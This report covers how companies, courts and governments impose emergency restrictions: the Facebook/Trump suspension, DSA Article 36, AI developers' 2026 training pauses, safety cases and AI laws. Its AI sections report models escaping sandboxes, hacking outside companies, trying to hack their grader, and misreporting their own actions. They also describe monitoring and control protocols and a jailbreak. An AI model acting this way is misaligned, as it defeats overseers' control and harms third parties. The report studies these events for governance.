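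More intrusively, the US government has used court orders to reach the infected computers themselves. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let it replace the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet and send the infected machines a command that stopped the malicious program. A 2016 change to the federal rules allowed a judge to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI announced that it had used warrants to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of private email servers, and that it was trying to notify the owners. The owners had not consented, but a judge had approved the search in advance.

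### Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump

On January 6, 2021, while supporters of President Trump were attacking the US Capitol, Facebook removed two of his posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely on both Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's contract with users gave it wide freedom to restrict accounts, but its published penalties did not include a suspension with no end date and no stated conditions for ending it.

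Two weeks later Facebook referred the case to its Oversight Board. The company had set up the Board to review its content decisions, and it pays for it through a trust. Facebook had promised to carry out the Board's rulings on individual cases, but not its wider policy recommendations. The Board is more independent than an internal department because members can disagree with the company without losing their posts, but its authority still comes from Facebook's promise.

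The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), published on May 5, upheld the restriction but called the indefinite penalty "indeterminate and standardless". The Board noted that Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a set time or disable it permanently. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty consistent with the rules for other users. The Board's press release (Oversight Board, 2021) added that Facebook had invented the penalty without clear criteria and left itself total discretion over when to lift it.

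The Board refused to choose the penalty for Facebook because it thought the company was trying to avoid its responsibility. It also could not compel Facebook to provide evidence. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about how the platform's design had increased the visibility of Trump's posts.

In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, Nick Clegg (2021), then in charge of Facebook's public affairs, welcomed the board's finding that unprecedented circumstances had justified the suspension. On June 4 he announced a new scale of penalties, from one month to two years, for public figures who broke the rules during civil unrest. Trump received the maximum, counted from January 7. After two years, the company would consult experts on whether the risk to public safety had receded, and could extend the suspension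 if it had not.

The protocol only partly resolved the complaint about an open-ended penalty, because Facebook could keep extending the suspension. Facebook also judged Trump by a scale it wrote five months after his posts. A criminal court could not do this, since a person must be able to know the penalty before committing the offence. But under the old rules he might have been banned permanently, so the new scale may have worked in his favour. Future offenders at least had a published range of penalties.

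Facebook, renamed Meta in October 2021, announced in January 2023 that it would restore Trump's accounts and suspend him for between one month and two years if he broke the rules again. In July 2024, when Trump was about to become the Republican candidate for president, Meta withdrew these special penalties, arguing that voters should be able to hear from the candidates on the same basis. Meta had written the restrictions and could remove them without asking the Board.

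Trump had sued the company in July 2021, claiming that it had violated his right to free speech. The claim looked weak, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, and a judge dismissed his similar case against Twitter in 2022. Meta nevertheless agreed to pay $25 million to settle in January 2025, shortly after he returned to the presidency. The settlement left the legal question undecided, and Meta may have agreed to it more because a quarrel with a sitting president was risky than because the suspension was hard to defend.

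### What each route offered the people affected

Regulation, contract, court order and private review gave outsiders different chances to object.

| Route | When someone outside the company decided | Whom the decision bound | What a person wrongly affected could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA regulation | After the recall | Every manufacturer of the listed products | Comment on the rule or challenge it in court |
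| ICANN waiver | Before or after the blocking | ICANN and the company that asked | Complain to the company or sue it |
| Court order | Before the takedown | The people and companies named in the order | Ask the judge to change it, often after the damage |
| Oversight Board | Four months after the suspension | Facebook, by its own promise | Appeal about a post, if the Board chose to hear the case |

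Of these routes, only the court order regularly required an independent decision before the company acted. It took the most preparation, and each order covered a single operation. The FDA's regulation came after the company had acted, but it settled the matter for a whole industry. It was also the easiest to write, because requiring a seal on a bottle doesn't restrict speech or cut off websites. Facebook could not have obtained a similar regulation in the United States, because the First Amendment would prevent the government from requiring a platform to silence a politician on such grounds.

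### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has given a public authority the power to demand emergency measures from platforms. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, the draft included only voluntary protocols for crises. The Commission suggested a compulsory mechanism during the final negotiations in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. European Business Review quotes the Commission's explanation that in extraordinary circumstances "an online platform may not be prepared", even if it had met all its ordinary duties.

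The result was Article 36, whose text appears in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The process has several steps:

1. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators, recommends action.
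2. The Commission may then require one or more companies to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat.
3. It may also require them to find and apply effective and proportionate measures, such as changing their recommendation systems or displaying official information prominently.
4. The companies report back, and the Commission can tell them to reconsider measures that it finds inadequate.

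The measures can last for three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it. Each company chooses its own measures, so the Commission could not use Article 36 to order Facebook to suspend a particular politician. But a company can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act, so it may do whatever it thinks the Commission wants.

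Digital rights groups objected to the original proposal because it would have let the Commission declare a crisis alone. Negotiators responded by requiring a recommendation from the Board and adding time limits. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* argues that vague definitions still leave the Commission with a lot of power. The objection is reasonable, since "public security" could cover anything from an invasion to a riot. The required recommendation is a stronger check than the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee, because the Commission cannot act without the recommendation, whereas the WHO's director-general can overrule the committee's advice.

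The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 by early 2026. When disinformation spread after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Board did not yet exist, so the Commission sent platforms formal requests for information and urged governments to coordinate. Since the Board began work in February 2024, the Commission has kept using its ordinary powers. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the platform X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the Act. The Commission was also preparing an incidents and crisis protocol with the Board to coordinate responses to major cases of information manipulation.

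The Commission has not used this power, perhaps because the threshold is high enough to restrain it, or because platforms cooperate knowing the power exists. As a result, no court has yet had to decide what counts as a crisis, or how far the Commission may go in rejecting the measures a company has chosen.

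## AI developers' pauses and the company rules that followed

The European Commission can require large platforms to act in a crisis, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, paused their own work in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI interrupted the training of its most advanced models twice within about two months, dropped a planned release, and began to require safety cases before major training runs. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, nine months after it had abandoned an earlier promise to pause if its models became too dangerous. Neither company needed permission to stop its own work, so these were unilateral safety interventions rather than emergency actions in the strict sense.

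### How company safety frameworks work

In a safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy was the first of its kind, and its central promise is that Anthropic will test whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and will not release a model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly sets thresholds, called High and Critical, for several types of danger.

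AI companies write their own safety policies and can rewrite them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three early policies. All three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient, but they stated only an intention to explore outside oversight.

Internal bodies mainly oversee compliance. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that OpenAI's committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. This is the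 clearest power any of these bodies has, but nobody outside the company can make the committee use it.

New laws have led both companies to write a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own practices, some of which go further. The new framework applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal use, so it doesn't seem to cover most of the training rules that OpenAI adopted later that year.

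Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended this loose way of making rules in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024). He acknowledged that the companies' commitments were often vague and poorly justified, but compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. Waiting for mature research, he argued, could take decades. He suggested that critics pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open. This standard is fair for a new field, but it does not distinguish a revision that fixes a mistake from one that removes an inconvenient promise.

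### Anthropic adds safeguards and drops a pledge

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with weapons. The company applied them as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said "our modeling suggests" that a novice might be able to make a dangerous virus.

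Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had weakened a related promise. In 2023 the company had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the warning signs that a model was approaching ASL-4. By May 2025 it had set broad thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its version history, but not in the main list of changes.

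In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that had crossed a danger threshold if it couldn't be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced the pledge with a more flexible set of responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

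In the new policy, Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem because the overall danger depends on what several developers do. But in the old policy, it had promised safeguards regardless of what other developers did. The new version lists what the whole industry would need to do and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do itself.

The argument has some merit, because a pause by one careful company could let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic's rivals were always likely to be racing when the time came to honor the pledge, so a pledge that can be dropped because of competition offers little assurance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also hoped that the policy would put pressure on competitors and eventually inspire binding regulation, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow with similar policies, but Anthropic then withdrew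 the strictest part of its own.

### OpenAI from July to October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safety limits because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models used a software flaw to reach the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

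Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stressed that the models had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable group of models with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He urged all developers to act as if the incident had happened to them.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader rewards its successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives another reason for the pause besides the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had early evidence that a new model,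 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills.

When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

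The August pause led to a standing procedure. OpenAI's monitoring system checks for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards, and is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, researchers are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The person on duty therefore does not have to justify a shutdown, as with the gas reading in the imaginary chemical plant.

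The new monitoring did not prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on September 20 a research model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2, but September 20 fits better with OpenAI's statement that the pause began 11 days before October 1.

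OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. But the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route that let agents reach the internet easily while hiding from its monitors. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1.

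The September pause has therefore ended, although OpenAI did not publish its account of the restart until October 23. OpenAI kept one restriction, training frontier models without live internet access, which it will lift when it considers its safeguards adequate.

On September 28, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

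OpenAI said the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision to hold the model back as normal business, on the grounds that users would not have liked it. Even a company that cared little about catastrophe would have commercial reasons to hold back such a product, so this decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the training pauses are.

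### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In British nuclear power, for example, an operator submits its safety case to a regulator, which can refuse permission to proceed.

Altman said on September 14 that OpenAI now wrote safety cases before training runs that it expected to "significantly increase capability". According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), he explained that older frameworks had focused on the release of finished models and neglected what might happen during development, a gap that the Hugging Face incident had exposed. He made the announcement six days before the September escape, and it is unclear whether the training run involved had a safety case.

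On September 29 OpenAI published guidelines covering alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had a stricter rule for research, under which every job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case.

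| Question | OpenAI's published practice | What remains discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a safety case? | A training run expected to increase capability significantly; from November, any research job that uses a model as an agent | How large an increase is significant |
| Who approves it? | The guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee also examines the decision |
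| What should it contain? | Evidence on alignment, containment and monitoring, the remaining risks, and any dissent | How strong the evidence must be |
| What happens if monitors detect a problem? | A central system can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds | Which problems justify a stop, and when work may restart |

The central system, called Control Room, makes the November rule harder to ignore than an ordinary company policy. A researcher needs an identification number from Control Room to start a job, and the software checks that number each time the model generates output. If Control Room fails, no jobs can run. But a link to an approved case shows only that somebody approved the case. Its argument may still be weak, and one case might cover many different jobs.

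OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before outside release. It says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so neither body is guaranteed to see a particular case. All the approvers named in the guidelines work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Mowshowitz would also let the board and technical staff veto a run, so that no single level of management holds that power alone.

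OpenAI's rule is now a written internal protocol, partly enforced by software. The September guidelines invite comments from other researchers, but OpenAI decides whether to change its practice in response.

### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Anthropic had its own incidents in 2026. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organisations. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings, such as computer networks, in which a model practises tasks.

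The measures announced on November 30 had no such trigger. Amodei (2026) calls them "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and hopes to formalise them over time. Constantin (2026) reports the main ones in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| Measure | Stated purpose | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | Protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment | Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January |
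| General release of new frontier models on hold | Improve the classifiers that detect misuse | When Anthropic judges that the classifiers have improved enough |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps research on more capable successors | Begin to limit recursive self-improvement | Anthropic calls it an experiment and may lengthen it |

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The weights are the numbers it learns, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement.

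Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he described the step as proactive. This makes the delay more like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA than like OpenAI's pauses, though Berg's committee asked an entire field to stop and Anthropic delayed only its own training. It also makes the right length harder to judge, because OpenAI had a faulty setting to repair after the September escape, whereas Anthropic has to decide how much better its security and alignment ought to be.

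Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites the registration document that Anthropic filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. The filing said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The post complains that Anthropic presented the delay first as a business risk and then, after the share sale, as proof of leadership on safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the earlier filing makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay.

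The 14-day wait came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier developer. It also exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic itself must enforce the line between exempt work and the rest. A model that finds errors in training software, for instance, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

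In February Anthropic argued against unilateral commitments, and nine months later it took several unilateral steps. It can reconcile the two because the November measures are actions already under way, with end dates it controls, rather than promises about what it will do at a given danger level. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he names no test that would show this and nobody else who could decide it.

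### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta had similar incidents in 2026. Google disclosed on September 18, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May. In August, Meta said that a misconfigured test had let its Muse model reach the internet and hack another company.

Google DeepMind has a framework much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal safety councils review the response. Early in 2026, the company's chief executive expressed a concern similar to Amodei's, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulation. On November 29, a day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in Gemini's performance to self-improvement.

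PYMNTS presented Meta as accelerating while OpenAI slowed down in August. That contrast weakened in September, when Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported that month. Less public evidence is available on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It published a risk management framework in 2025 but seems not to have announced a comparable pause.

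These differences suggest that an incident alone does not make a company stop work. OpenAI may have responded more strongly because its breach was more serious than the others and the victim made it public. Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so some may have paused work without saying so.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research. It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run it. In a post on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they added that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. These are the company's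 own claims, but a pause in training plainly leaves staff and expensive computers with less of their usual work to do.

Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company that cared only about speed would have reason to keep those people where they were. But some of the work also protects Anthropic's business. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a company that sells access to its models would want to protect their weights anyway.

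The evidence from product launches is mixed. Constantin reports that the hold on general release delayed some. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a model that was not yet earning revenue. But Amodei wrote in October that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

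Anthropic had also held back a product before the company was rich. In the summer of 2022 it finished the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The episode is better evidence that the company was sincere at the time than that one company's restraint slows the others.

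Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on November 30, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, but this does not show that investors approved of the delay. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which required some funds to buy it. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors had been able to read about the delay since October.

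### What outsiders can check

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, a team from an outside organisation with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. OpenAI made the same commitment. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, the evaluators rely on an agreement with the company.

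Both companies have since given outsiders internal access. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. At OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in internal systems. Neither finding was flattering, which is some evidence that outsiders given access do more than endorse the companies they review.

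In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitments but argues that neither company has given full employee-like access, mainly because both want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see how a model is trained may miss the faults that a training pause is meant to fix. The companies have a legitimate reason to guard their secrets, but they also decide which ones are too valuable to show evaluators.

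Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Embedded evaluators could in principle answer that objection by checking the schedule and confirming when the run starts. They could also check whether staff respected the 14-day wait and report any breach, but they could not stop the run.

Under securities law, Anthropic could face legal claims if it misled investors in its registration document, so its statement there that it had delayed pretraining carries more weight than a statement in an essay. The law would not require Anthropic to continue the delay after January, or to meet any particular safety standard before starting pretraining.

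## Efforts to write AI developers' measures into law

Anthropic and OpenAI can end most of their 2026 measures whenever they like. But since January 2026, a California statute has held large developers legally responsible for following the safety frameworks they publish, and New York and the European Union have passed laws on the same subject. The California and New York laws do not let regulators halt a training run or a release. The US government used export-control law to force a leading model off the market in June 2026. By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking Congress for binding national rules.

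### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each such company must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, when it adds safeguards, how it protects its models' weights and who inside the company checks all this.

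If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every major release, then skips the tests to beat a rival, California's attorney general can now sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, the company would have risked little more than bad publicity, unless someone could show that it had deceived customers or investors. The fine for each violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under the law, so the company may worry more about the lawsuit than the fine.

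SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" if necessary. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. An innocent explanation is that legal duties must be settled, while internal policies need room for experiment. But the attorney general can then enforce only the narrower document. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which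 would cover some lies about the voluntary policy but would not stop a company from changing its mind about it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and the Act protects certain employees who report dangers. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

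### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban on release. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets higher fines for repeat violations. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November.

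In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315 as a third law of this kind. He describes all three as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Such laws cannot require a pause, which is why he argues that it is time for something stronger.

Two California bills cover the people who would check AI developers' claims. Lehane (2026) summarises them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written for OpenAI, where he runs global affairs. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. The legislature had passed both by September 9, 2026 and sent them to Governor Newsom. Neither bill would stop a model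 by itself, but any later law that depends on outside assessment will need assessors whom both the government and the companies trust.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the Code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risk meets them. The company again writes the promise itself, but the European Commission can judge whether it is adequate.

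| Law | Dates | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | None, unless the company's own framework promises a stop |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None, with the same exception |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |

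The Commission's power covers the European market. The Commission could keep a model off that market, but a company willing to give up European sales could go on training the model's successor in California.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, it could not reliably screen users by nationality.

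The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found it and that the government believed it gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter didn't include enough detail for anyone to check either account.

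Commerce used an "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, the department can use one to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first publishing a rule for comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

This letter applied the method unusually broadly. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds the choice of the regulation odd, because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models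 made possible. Under the order, a Canadian engineer in Seattle without permanent residence would have needed a licence to use Fable.

Anthropic would have had trouble challenging the letter in court. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the statute under which people normally sue federal agencies, so the company could have argued only that the letter was unconstitutional or that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead. Commerce first let selected organisations use Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

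Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though Congress had never required developers to get approval before offering a model to Americans. The suspension was therefore an emergency action in the strict sense, taken at the limits of the authority granted by a statute written for another purpose. It also showed signs of becoming a practice. Gold reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

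### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that the companies would police themselves. The Accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding".

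The Accord has no other binding force. A president cannot create a legal duty by signing a document with companies unless a statute or contract backs it, and the Accord sets no penalty. If a signatory publicly claimed to follow the Accord and did not, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive, as it does with broken privacy policies. This would not apply to a signatory that withdrew, because withdrawing is not deceptive.

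### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has called for steadily stronger laws. In 2025 his company, Anthropic, supported disclosure rules because he thought legislators could not yet tell which risks to target. In June 2026 he proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside assessors would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Fable suspension shows why a company might want those protections. So does the government's earlier attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Lawfare calls "legally dubious".

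In November Amodei extended the idea from release to training and set out five principles for a federal law. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises the principles and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Proposed legal duty | What Anthropic does already | What the law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports | A duty that Anthropic could not drop |
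| Submit to testing by the government or licensed assessors | Lets American and British government testers and private groups attack its safeguards | Power to block both release and internal training |
| Admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Has had an agreement with METR since October | Legal standing like that of bank supervisors |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one | Waits 14 days, with safety work exempt | A longer wait, which a qualified agency could extend |
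| Stop at capability thresholds until safety and security have caught up | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks and put general releases on hold | Someone other than Anthropic to judge when safety has caught up |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without the wait, a new model could begin work on its successor the day its training ended, leaving people no time to study the new model first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks even a short wait prevents this.

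The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extreme danger. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because the previous model could keep helping with research during each wait.

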